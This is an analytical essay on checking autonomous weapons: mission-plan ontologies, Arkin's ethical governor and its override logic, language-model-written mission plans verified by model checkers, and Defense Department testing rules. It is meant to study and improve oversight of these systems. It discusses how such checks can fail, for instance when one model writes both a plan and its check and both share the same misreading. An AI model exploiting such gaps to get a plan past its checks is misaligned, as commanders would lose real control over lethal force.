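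But programmers make mistakes, so the code in the vehicle may not match the procedure in the proof. The group guards against this with a time limit. If the search exceeds it, the tactical level stops the search and reports failure, which the plan already has a branch for. The commander therefore doesn't need to know whether the search would have ended. All the constraints also stay in force during the search, and an impending breach ends it immediately. Neither safeguard helps if the search finishes on time with the wrong answer.

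### Rules about missions and vehicles

An officer could give the same 15 branches to a submarine that has no sonar, and tests of the automaton would all give the same results. The Mission Execution Ontology is meant to catch such mismatches. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relationships between them. The group bases its ontology on description logic, a family of logics whose vocabulary is deliberately limited so that a program called a reasoner can always determine, in finite time, whether a set of statements contradicts itself.

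The statements are in OWL, the web ontology language, and take the form of three-part facts. Brutzman and Blais give examples from a mission to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. One of them links the goal of launching, through the relationship "has next on succeed", to the goal of travelling to the search area. Alongside the facts there are general rules, of which five matter most here:

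| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∃startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1.startsWith | A mission starts with exactly one goal |
| M6 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(hasConstraint(M,C) ∘ canIdentify(V,C)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint on it |
| M7 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(includes(M,G) ∘ hasCapability(V,G)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it is capable of every goal in it |
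| C3 | appliesTo ∘ includes ⊑ appliesTo | A constraint on a mission is a constraint on every goal in it |
| G7 | Goal(G) ⊑ ¬follows(G,G) | A goal cannot follow itself |

⊑ means that whatever fits the left side must also fit the right. ∃ means "some", ∀ means "all", ⊓ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ∘ links two relationships in a chain. To "identify" a constraint is to recognise that a breach is coming. "Follows" includes following indirectly, so G7 forbids a loop through four goals as well as a goal that directly follows itself.

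Suppose a planner assigns the sampling mission to a small submarine with good navigation and no sonar.

1. The mission has a constraint that the vehicle must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. By C3, this applies to all five goals.
2. Under a supporting rule, V4, a vehicle can identify a constraint if it has a feature that can test it. The navigation system can test navigational accuracy, so the submarine can identify that constraint.
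3. The submarine's record states that it cannot identify the constraint about surface vessels.
4. By M6 it therefore cannot perform the mission. The planner has entered that it can, the two statements contradict each other, and the reasoner rejects the plan.

The planner can now fit a sonar, pick another submarine, or delete the constraint, and the plan will pass. The ontology allows a mission to have no constraints, so an order to attack every vessel in Area A could be valid. The Naval Postgraduate School lists checking for the necessary ethical constraints as a job for future queries. Until then, the ontology can be used to detect a constraint that the vehicle can't observe, but not one that the planner left out.

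M6 also has a smaller gap. It covers constraints on the whole mission, and C3 applies those to the goals, but none of the listed rules applies a goal's constraints to the mission. The check could therefore miss the shipping-lane constraint, which covers only Goals 1 to 4. The group points out that one more rule would fix this.

Brutzman and colleagues say the ontology can show that no possible execution of a mission breaks a constraint. This holds only if every "can identify" entry in the record is true, which the ontology provides no way to check. The entries also don't record how reliable the identification is, so a sonar that misses half the trawlers could get the same entry as one that misses none.

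### When a missing fact is no objection

The group admits that several rules are easier to write on paper than in OWL 2, the version of the language it uses. The hard ones are M6, M7 and V5, under which a vehicle is capable of a goal if it meets all the goal's requirements. Each of them compares two lists. M6, for example, checks that every one of the mission's constraints is among those the vehicle can identify. OWL 2 cannot directly express such a comparison. It can easily express the reverse inference, that if a vehicle can perform a mission then it can identify all the mission's constraints.

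The planner enters "performable by this submarine" as a claim to be tested, but the reasoner can take it as a fact and infer from it that the submarine can detect surface vessels. This is backwards for a safety check, which is supposed to establish whether the submarine has that ability.

The reasoner reports no problem because OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the file may still be true. This suits the web, where a restaurant's page may omit its telephone number even though the restaurant has one. A safety check should make the opposite assumption, as an airline does when it refuses to board a traveller whose name is not on the passenger list. If there is no record of a working sonar, the submarine should stay in harbour. Under the open-world assumption, a plan may pass if the planner leaves the sonar line blank, even though it would be rejected if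 she recorded that there is no sonar.

Forgotten branches can go undetected in the same way. The ontology allows at most one next goal for each outcome of a goal, but the group's rules, as worded, do not require one. Requiring one might not help. Brutzman and colleagues found that restrictions meant to limit the world sometimes add to it, because the reasoner infers things that nobody mentioned. If a branch were missing, it could infer that a next goal exists but that the planner has not named it yet. The automaton's definition, by contrast, rules out missing branches.

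OWL also does not assume that two names stand for two things. If a plan mistakenly has two starting goals, M1 should expose the error, but the reasoner may infer that "Goal 1" and "Goal 3" are names for the same goal unless the planner states that they are distinct. By 2022 the group was exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has a required form, to get around these peculiarities. An ordinary program could also make the same check as M6 in a few lines, by looking for a feature to test each constraint and rejecting the plan if it finds none.

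The group already uses separate code to check G7, the ban on loops. It says OWL cannot express G7 because the rule concerns particular goals and not goals in general. A more exact reason is that OWL 2 lets an author declare that nothing may bear a certain relationship to itself, but not if the relationship is transitive. "Follows" is transitive because if B follows A and C follows B, then C follows A. The language's designers excluded that combination to keep reasoning decidable, meaning that a program can always finish it. The ontology can therefore forbid a goal from immediately following itself, but finding longer loops requires a query that runs after the reasoner has worked out which goals follow which.

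Blais and Brutzman (2020), in *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*, ran a reasoner on their counter-piracy mission. It found two goals that led straight back to themselves, an error nobody had noticed, and the group corrected them. This is good evidence that the method finds real mistakes. However, their separate offline check had missed problems they expected it to find, and they made a note to find out why.

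They also asked which goals in the sailor-overboard mission had an end condition, got an empty answer, and marked this as something to fix. It may not have been a fault, because the group's earlier description of the ontology says a goal gets its end condition only after a vehicle has carried it out. A plan that nobody has run should therefore have none. If the ontology's builders can be unsure what an empty answer means, an officer who relies on it will need help interpreting one.

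### The case against reasoning at the top level

Before the group adopted fixed branches, its first submarine, Phoenix, ran its missions in the 1990s from a Prolog program. The program was given rules, facts and goals, and searched for a proof that the mission could be carried out. If it found none, it aborted the mission. Phoenix succeeded in all its missions in the water, but the engineers could not show beforehand that it would behave properly in every case.

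They then argue more broadly that rules and facts are the axioms of a mathematical system, and that in general nobody can prove such a system complete. By their account, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that even the arithmetic of whole numbers cannot have an axiomatic basis. If the axioms also contain a contradiction, the vehicle's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Artificial intelligence relies on this kind of reasoning or on statistical pattern recognition. They conclude that it has no place at the top level of a potentially lethal robot, because no commander could realistically take responsibility for what it did.

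A mission plan written as a finite graph without loops can be checked completely, which is usually impossible for a program that works out its actions from general principles. Contradictory rules are also dangerous, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A commander who has to answer for the result therefore has good reason to prefer the graph.

Gödel's theorem adds very little to this. Arithmetic has axioms, but Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. A mission with five goals, three areas and six constraints need not involve arithmetic that strong, and a computer can answer questions about a finite list by checking each item.

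Incompleteness would also be a fairly harmless defect in a submarine like Phoenix. If a workable plan existed but the program could not prove it, Phoenix would abort and go home. A commander should worry more about a false rule, such as one that classes every unlit vessel as hostile. Gödel's theorem is not about false rules, and a finite graph can contain the same mistake.

The group would do better to cite the result that Alonzo Church and Turing reached in 1936, that no method can decide for every statement of predicate logic whether it is provable. But this too concerns the logic as a whole, and restricted parts of it, such as description logic, are decidable. The group's own Mission Execution Ontology is a set of rules and facts from which a program draws conclusions, so it shows that such systems can be checkable. Brutzman and colleagues rejected Prolog for validating missions as "potentially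 undecidable", but a plan with 15 branches and no loops is as easy to check in Prolog as in any other language.

An image classifier is hard to check by logic because nobody can list all the images it might receive or write down exactly what would make each answer right. Undecidability is not an obstacle here, since the classifier performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always gives an answer. Brutzman and Blais accept learned software for sorting contacts into friend, foe, neutral and unknown, if people apply it carefully, but reject it for following rules of engagement. This division keeps the orders readable, but the branch the vehicle takes may still depend on a classifier that engineers can test only statistically. The vehicle could therefore follow a sound plan and still attack a trawler that the classifier mistook for a foe.

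### Plans that a language model writes

When the group made its case, the main alternative to a plan written by people was a robot that reasoned at sea. Language models have since made it practical for software to write the plan beforehand. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes a project in which Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for two real robot arms. The developers then froze the programs so that nothing could rewrite them. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, with no person or AI agent involved while they ran.

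Having a language model draft the plan weakens the case against AI at the top level less than it might seem to, because the group objects to a vehicle that decides what to do by methods nobody can check beforehand. If a language model drafts the 15 branches and an officer approves them, the vehicle still follows a fixed graph, and a program can still check the plan by running all 57 sequences, as it would if a person had written it.

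The survey reports one discouraging comparison of ways to structure AI-written programs. Finite-state machines succeeded in 18.14 percent of trials on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, against 70 percent for programs spread over several files. Different models wrote the finite-state machines, so the comparison is not clean. The tasks also involved handling objects, which the group's design assigns to the tactical level, where it permits more complicated software. I would not conclude from this that a finite-state plan is a bad way to order a submarine from one area to the next.

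Other recent work relies more on formal checks. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses language models to translate a plan written in ordinary words into a graph of states, and its requirements into linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program called a model checker then tests whether the graph meets the requirements.

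Model checking weakens the case for a strict ban on loops in mission plans. People need loop-free plans to rehearse every sequence themselves, but a model checker can handle loops because it examines the plan's states, which are finite in number even when the possible paths are not. It can prove that a vehicle never attacks before receiving permission, however many times the vehicle repeats a loop.

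A model checker could also have caught the oddity in the submarine's orders, but only if someone had first thought to require that the submarine not return without either a sample or a search of Area B. Given that requirement, the checker would produce a counterexample in which the search of Area A succeeds, the sampling fails, and the submarine heads for recovery.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* also covers systems that handle missing facts more safely than OWL does. One of them, NeSyRo, checks generated code against the task's specification and tests whether the conditions for each action hold in what the robot has observed. If an observation is missing, NeSyRo writes code to get it. The survey reports that on a real robot arm with a partial view of its surroundings, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials, compared with 10.6 percent for an earlier method without these checks. NeSyRo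 took 7 irreversible actions and the earlier method took 53, a difference that is more relevant to weapons than the success rates are.

Language models make planning mistakes. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans for 71 instructions from five small models and found the same three types of error in all five models. This is a reason to check plans, but it is a poor guide to how often a current model would get one wrong, because the models tested had at most three billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones. The paper also found that guidance from temporal logic considerably improved the checking.

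The harder question is who writes the requirements. *As You Wish* (2026), on mission planning for farm robots, leaves people out altogether. One language model writes the plan, and a separate one, which has not seen the plan, writes the temporal-logic rules for checking it. The paper says this mirrors the role of human oversight. This method may well catch slips, and that could be enough on a farm. However, *When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that when the same model writes both a program and its check, both can contain the same misreading of the task, so the program passes. Using a second model reduces this danger, but two models trained on similar text may still misread an order in the same way.

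In the rule that the boat must not attack without permission, "permission" might mean approval to attack that vessel, or a general release of weapons that the commander gave an hour earlier. If both models use the second meaning, the plan will pass and the proof will be correct, even if the officer meant the first. She can say which she means in one sentence, so she should at least read the rules in plain words before she relies on the proof.

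## Software that can veto the use of force on board the weapon

A planner can forbid an armed boat from attacking near a hospital ship, but she cannot know where the hospital ship will be when the boat finds its target. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software on board the weapon that would check each attack just before it happened and could veto it. His group built a prototype of this "ethical governor" with US Army funding and demonstrated it in simulation in 2009.

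Arkin named his governor after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When that software issues a command to fire, the governor can let it through, change the weapon or the release point, or block it. If the command is blocked, the robot continues its mission and the operator gets a message about the rule that prevented it from firing.

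### Rules that forbid and rules that oblige

The governor's prohibitions come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, a force's orders about when to fight. Its obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it may not fire on a lawful target unless someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that this helps to assign responsibility, because the operator can see beforehand what she is authorising.

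Each rule has a description in plain English and a logical condition. The condition for cultural property is `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`, where "discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Rules from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, which no one can change alone. The rules of engagement for each mission go into a temporary store.

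The governor also needs facts in logical form. The robot's recognition software has to label each object, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attach a measure of certainty. People decide before the mission how much certainty it requires. The governor combines the labels with maps and mission data into statements such as "target is within the kill zone", the area where commanders have authorised attacks. Each time the robot proposes an action, the governor gathers fresh evidence and works through these steps:

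1. Check that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that a person has accepted responsibility.
2. Check that the identification is certain enough. If it is not, the robot does not fire, but it may move to get a better view.
3. Check every prohibition, and block the attack if any applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, tell friendly forces to take a prisoner.
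4. Check the obligations. If none applies, do not fire.
5. Look for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without too much collateral damage. If there are none, block the attack.

### How the governor weighs civilian deaths

In the last step, the governor starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It tries each release point that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and uses the weapon's blast radius to estimate casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the point with the lowest total, which is labelled "carnage" in the program. If that total is still too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon.

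The limit on collateral damage depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin's group made these values up for the demonstration. In a real weapon, the software would estimate the damage, but a person would have to rate the target, and someone would already have decided how many civilian deaths each rating permits.

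The governor tries weapons in order and stops at the first one that passes, so it minimises the harm from that weapon without checking whether a smaller one would do less. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. A commander who compared the weapons might still prefer the larger bomb, since in the group's figures it had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile had only a 20 percent chance.

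### A funeral and a taxi

In the demonstration, a simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs over two kill zones. Its control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to stop. The group assigned military necessity a value of 2.

In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone and the drone had identified them, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In the second, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and the order to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building, found one that spared both, and allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

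These runs show that the program applied its rules as intended in two prepared cases. The researchers supplied nearly everything that would have been difficult to determine in a war. The enemy had already been identified for the drone, its map showed the cemetery and the hospital, and somebody had chosen the necessity level. The researchers said they assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately.

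The simulated funeral was based on a real event. In 2006, according to an Associated Press report that Arkin and his colleagues cite, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. They treat this as legally required. But the legal protection of cultural property has exceptions when an enemy uses the place for military purposes, so the decision may partly have been a choice. The simulated drone held back because researchers who knew the story had given it a rule for that situation, which the people involved in 2006 did not have.

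### Who may overrule the governor

Arkin's group also designed a "responsibility advisor", a program that the operator must complete before a mission. She enters her name, her military number and the date of her last training, and picks a mission that a superior has approved. The program shows her each obligation in turn, then any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and she has to accept them all. Finally, she types her name to take responsibility for the mission.

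During the mission the operator can stop an attack immediately from her console. Making the robot fire after the governor, the veto software, has blocked an attack is deliberately harder. Two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must each send a code, and the operator must read and tick off every rule she is about to break. The system then records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether to allow this override at all, and suggest that it may be wiser to leave it out so that the system can err only by not firing.

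The governor's override logic uses an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws its own permission. If the operator's override is still on, it becomes a command to fire. The two-person rule should catch this, but separate controls for stopping and firing would be safer.

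A typed name is good evidence of who authorised a mission but much weaker evidence that the person understood it. The group had built only part of the advisor by 2009. In its one reported trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right duties. Whether such warnings change operators' decisions was still under study.

### The argument from greater reliability

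Arkin thinks robots need only behave better in battle than soldiers, who often behave badly. He doesn't expect them to be perfect. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

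In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure because it need not protect itself. It would have no anger or fear, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. It also need not discard evidence that contradicts its expectations, a human habit that he believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It might even report crimes by the soldiers around it. If such robots would save civilians, Arkin thinks there could even be a moral duty to use them.

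The survey is strong evidence that soldiers fall short, but it cannot show how a robot would have performed in the same situations. Even without anger, a robot will kill a farmer if it mistakes him for a fighter.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, objects mainly that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends on recognition software nobody has yet developed. He argues that sensors may detect a human being but reveal little about whether that person is a combatant. The law also doesn't define a civilian precisely enough for a programmer, since Additional Protocol I mostly specifies who is not one.

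Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon to reduce collateral damage. If the target is near a school, software might do this and kill 50 children instead of 200. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve and how many children would die. Arkin's governor uses calculation for the easy problem and the necessity table for the hard one.

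The governor's prototype had a simple inference engine, which drew conclusions from its rules and facts, so Sharkey overstates his case when he says that the governor has none. Recognition has improved greatly since 2012, and telling a tank from a wheelchair is no longer the obstacle. A man with a rifle is harder to classify, because he may be a fighter, a policeman or someone guarding his sheep.

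Arkin concedes much of this, calling his work "baby-steps" and listing the recognition of combatants among the unsolved problems. He replies that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and that existing law already forbids the use of such weapons until someone has shown that they can meet its standards. He therefore supports a moratorium while research continues, and opposes a permanent ban. In his counterpoint to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he proposes limiting the robots to narrow missions alongside soldiers, mainly in wars between states. His examples are guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, countering snipers and clearing rooms.

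The perimeter is a good example because there should be no civilians there, unlike in a room being cleared, where a family may be hiding behind the door. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that narrow settings may make recognition much easier. But he argues that Arkin's standard of beating human soldiers assumes a controversial moral theory in which essentially only results matter. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends Arkin's standard but calls parts of his architecture dated.

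Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise an objection in *Programmed to Obey* that better recognition would not answer. They argue that even if machines obeyed the law better than people do, autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. A soldier can choose to spare someone, because the law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. Arkin's governor partly avoids this problem, since a commander can write narrow obligations to use force. But once an obligation applies, the robot will spare a legitimate target only if somebody has written in an exception.

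### Where a veto differs from a plan

Arkin and the Naval Postgraduate School group both want people to write the limits, but they place them differently.

| | Mission plan | Ethical governor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A planner writes the goals and limits, and an officer approves them | Specialists encode the law, commanders set the rules of engagement, and an operator accepts them |
| When the limits apply | Throughout a goal or mission | When the robot proposes to fire |
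| What follows a refusal | The next goal that the planner chose | The robot holds its fire and may replan |
| What the record can show | Which goals the vehicle attempted and how each ended | Which rule blocked a shot, and who accepted the mission or ordered an override |

The governor fits badly with the naval group's demand that officer and machine work from the same text. Arkin's operator reads a description of each rule, while the robot follows a formula that someone else wrote. In the group's own example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on any target near a cultural landmark. This makes the robot more cautious than the description requires, but another mistranslation could make it less cautious.

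A mission plan and a governor could work together. The plan might order a boat to attack three missile craft, while the governor checks each shot. If a ferry came too close, the governor would block the shot, and the boat would report "constraint" and follow whatever branch of the plan the officer had approved for that result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related combination, in which the mission plan becomes a legal instrument that software evaluates each time the machine acts. The scheme would also tie every AI system to at least one identified person or organisation.

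### What has come of the governor

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project "get little or no feedback" from the Defense Department. The idea has done better in civilian robotics. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) argued that robots that look after old people also need moral checks. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists Alan Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the results of possible actions and filters out unacceptable ones, among the governor's successors.

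In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid care robot nine rules for helping patients with diabetes. Under one rule, the robot must suspend an exercise session and alert a nurse if the patient has physical problems. Their software enforced the rules in simulation and on a real robot with negligible delay, so checking rules is evidently fast enough for a working robot. However, the robot still has to detect that the patient is unwell.

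Military researchers have recently written similar rules for language models. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), the rules for a simulated checkpoint forbid lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. Unlike Arkin's design, they never let an operator override the rules of engagement. *Policy Cards* (2025) goes further. Its rules for a drone planning assistant prohibit all autonomous use of force, refer target designation to a person, and require a permanent log of overrides.

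*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) says that any such check depends on correct rules, trustworthy evidence, and every consequential action passing through the check. In his demonstration, Arkin mainly tested whether the program followed its rules, and he assumed the evidence was trustworthy.

A newer experiment suggests that good evidence is not enough either. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that searched for military targets in 215 configurations. It classified enemies and bystanders well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have refrained, even in easy cases, and the researchers concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. The conditions they list for engaging a target concern the drone's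 confidence in what it has detected, and none mentions bystanders. A prohibition like the governor's might have helped, because the drone could already recognise bystanders.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work and is also paying for ways to measure such failures. Its *ASIMOV* programme develops benchmarks for how ready autonomous systems are for ethically difficult missions, and DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under it. The programme evaluates weapons and does not aim to build a governor.

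Weapons in use seem to have much simpler checks. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can finish an attack alone if jamming cuts their link in the last kilometre. They may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. Such a library can stop a weapon from attacking a bus, but not from attacking a tank beside a bus, unless the software also checks what is nearby.

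## Simulation and field testing

A sound plan and a library of permitted targets are of little use if the weapon cannot recognise what it meets, and only testing can show whether it does. Engineers usually begin with tests in which a person or a computer stands in for most of the weapon, because these are cheap and cannot sink a vessel. As their confidence grows, they use real equipment, test in open water and eventually have people try to defeat the weapon.

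| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal at a keyboard | Orders that lead somewhere the officer did not intend | Whether the vehicle would report its situation correctly |
| Simulation with modelled physics | Manoeuvres that the vehicle cannot complete in time | Anything the modellers left out or got wrong |
| Trials with real hardware | Faulty parts, poor links between computers, noisy sensors | Rare failures, and what an enemy might do |
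| Operational tests against an opponent | Weaknesses that a clever opponent can find in the time allowed | Tricks that nobody at the test range thought of |

### From the keyboard to a model of the sea

In one of the Naval Postgraduate School group's keyboard rehearsals of the submarine's mission, the tester answered "constraint" after every order. The program ordered a search of Area A, then the rendezvous, then the return to base, then printed "Mission Abort!" and stopped. A real submarine would be left somewhere in the ocean without orders. An officer who sees this in rehearsal can ask whether the submarine should surface, settle on the bottom or wait for a ship to collect it. The rehearsal does not show how often the submarine would run into trouble.

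The group's AUV Workbench, an open-source simulator, replaces her typing with a model of the vehicle and the water. It calculates how a vehicle moves in six degrees of freedom (three directions of travel and three of rotation). The engineers use it to rehearse missions and replay recorded ones. In one simulation, the vehicle planned a route around zones it had orders to avoid, then worked out a search pattern and followed it.

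A plan with no logical errors can still fail because of physical limits. Suppose the submarine moves at 3 knots and a trawler heads straight for it at 10. The submarine can get clear of the trawler by at most three-tenths of the distance at which it detected it. If it detects the trawler at 5,000 metres, as the plan requires, the two can pass 1,500 metres apart, which is more than the 1,000 metres in its orders. If it detects the trawler at 3,000 metres, they will pass within 900 metres of each other, whichever branch of the plan the submarine follows. A good simulator would also include the time the submarine needs to turn, which reduces these distances further.

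Modellers have to enter the sonar's range into the simulation. If they assume 5,000 metres and the real sonar reaches only 3,000 in a noisy harbour, the simulated submarine will keep its distance on every run, even if the real one might not.

The group's mission also runs in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analytic studies. The engineers describe this version as an independent implementation. It represents the mission graph in Python and models behaviour differently from the original Prolog program, but it produced matching results. This is decent evidence that the orders do not depend on the quirks of one programming language. A person again supplied the replies, so the test provides no further evidence about how the mission would work with real sensors or at sea.

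### Phoenix and Aries

The group built real submarines before it developed most of its theory. Work on Phoenix, a submarine about six feet long, began in 1990. The engineers tested it in a swimming pool and then in a test tank, where an operator watched it and a floating cable connected it to the network. Phoenix had thrusters across its body and could manoeuvre in tight spaces, so the engineers could do a good deal of testing in a tank.

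Real hardware brought problems that may not appear in simulation. The computer that steered Phoenix could not run the Prolog program that chose its goals. The engineers therefore put a second computer on board, connected the two, and ran simple missions in the tank to check that they worked together. After these tests, they took Phoenix into Monterey Bay, where all its missions succeeded.

The engineers designed its successor, Aries, for surveys in the open ocean. It was about eight feet long, weighed about 1,000 pounds and had no cross-body thrusters, so they could not debug its mission software thoroughly in a tank. They developed the AUV Workbench partly to make up for the limited tank testing. Aries then carried out missions in Monterey Bay using plans with success and failure branches, and the engineers could check every possible outcome of those plans.

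Brutzman and Blais state that neither submarine had ethical constraints at sea. Phoenix had ordinary safety monitoring, and when Aries sailed, the group had not yet thought of a separate branch for an impending violation. The sea trials are therefore evidence that a small submarine can follow a branching plan in open water, but not that it will keep to a commander's limits on the use of force.

Sea trials also tend to give engineers the least data about the worst failures, because a fully autonomous submarine may have to return before anyone can read its log. The group calls the loss of such data a common occupational hazard.

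### Four naval scenarios

In their 2020 report for Raytheon, Brutzman and Blais applied the constraints in four increasingly difficult scenarios and assigned each scenario a level of qualification.

| Scenario | What the unmanned vehicle does | What makes it harder | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds the sailor and stays close until rescue | It must keep out of the way of ships and aircraft, but an operator nearby can take over | Basic |
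| Lifeboat | Finds and tracks a lifeboat over the horizon | The radio link may fail, and fuel may run low | Intermediate |
| Pirate boats | Overtakes pirates chasing a merchant ship, warns them, and attacks if the commander orders it | The mission is long, may need lethal force, and may leave the vehicle short of ammunition | Advanced |
| Hospital-ship decoy | Responds to signals resembling a warship's that come from a hospital ship | An enemy is deliberately deceiving it | Operational standard |

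The group had demonstrated an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission in simulation, with a person supplying the replies, and had laid out all four missions in the AUV Workbench. It is unclear how much further the group had got, because Brutzman and Blais refer to simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions but write on the same page that demonstrations of the method are "now needed for all missions". They left field experiments for future work.

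The hospital-ship scenario explains the purpose of the constraints very well, but it is a weak test. The researchers wrote orders for the attacking craft that included no step for comparing the signals with other evidence, so the attack followed from those orders. A harder test would give the more careful craft misleading evidence as well, and put them in radio contact with a tired officer.

The researchers also cite an opposing precedent, the 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole* in Yemen, in which suicide attackers came alongside in a small boat that looked harmless. A weapon that waits for better evidence is less likely to attack a hospital ship by mistake, but it is slower to stop such a boat. If testers counted only wrongful attacks, a weapon that never fires would score best, so they also have to count the times a weapon fails to attack when it should.

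In an operational test, sailors would run the boat without its designers present, while another team tried to defeat the constraints by laying decoys and disguising its own craft. That team must be free to learn from each trial and try harsher tactics in the next. This is the best way to find weaknesses before a war. But each trial then differs from the last, so testers cannot simply pool the results as if they had repeated the same test.

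### What the Department of Defense requires

The Department of Defense applies its testing rules to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how it buys the weapon or whether its central test office oversees it. Testers must examine hardware and software, including resistance to cyberattack, and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when systems or their parts interact.

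Robots that each obey their orders can together behave in ways nobody anticipated. For example, two boats might search neighbouring strips of sea, each with orders to keep 1,000 metres from any vessel. If each counts the other as a vessel, both turn away as they approach the boundary, leaving a gap that neither searches. A tester who ran one boat at a time would never see the gap. Testers cannot write a checklist for behaviour they don't anticipate, so in practice they have to run many varied trials and look for surprises.

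The department also requires testing after the initial operational tests, because the software will keep changing. Engineers must test each change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states", which are variables or sets of variables that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state gets further testing as the central test office directs.

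A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes which states can lead to which others, may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. For example, an armed boat might have the states transit, search, track, attack and return, and have to track a target before attacking it. An update that lets it go straight from search to attack adds no states and changes only one entry in the matrix, but it allows the boat to fire after observing its target for much less time.

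This works well for software with a few states. But if engineers describe a boat by ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether its radio works and whether it has a target, it has 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible transitions between different ones. They have to group these, and may then overlook a dangerous transition inside a group.

Retraining a recognition model may leave the matrix unchanged. The boat still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but it may now track trawlers that it used to ignore. The general duty to test changes covers retraining, but the specific trigger for repeating the whole operational test may not, even though retraining can affect whom the weapon kills more than adding a state to the matrix would.

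The department also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is sensible because engineers may need to correct a fault quickly, such as the boat attacking ferries. But it also means a service can replace the software much faster than anyone can repeat the tests.

### Nearly three thousand clean trials

The department wants minimum thresholds for risk and reliability and makes its research chief responsible for overseeing them, but the directive gives no numbers. Suppose the threshold is fewer than one unintended engagement in 1,000 uses, and testers want 95 percent confidence that a boat meets it.

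If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the boat has a 0.999 chance of getting through one trial without such a failure. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need enough trials to make a clean record unlikely for a boat this bad, which means bringing that chance down to 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

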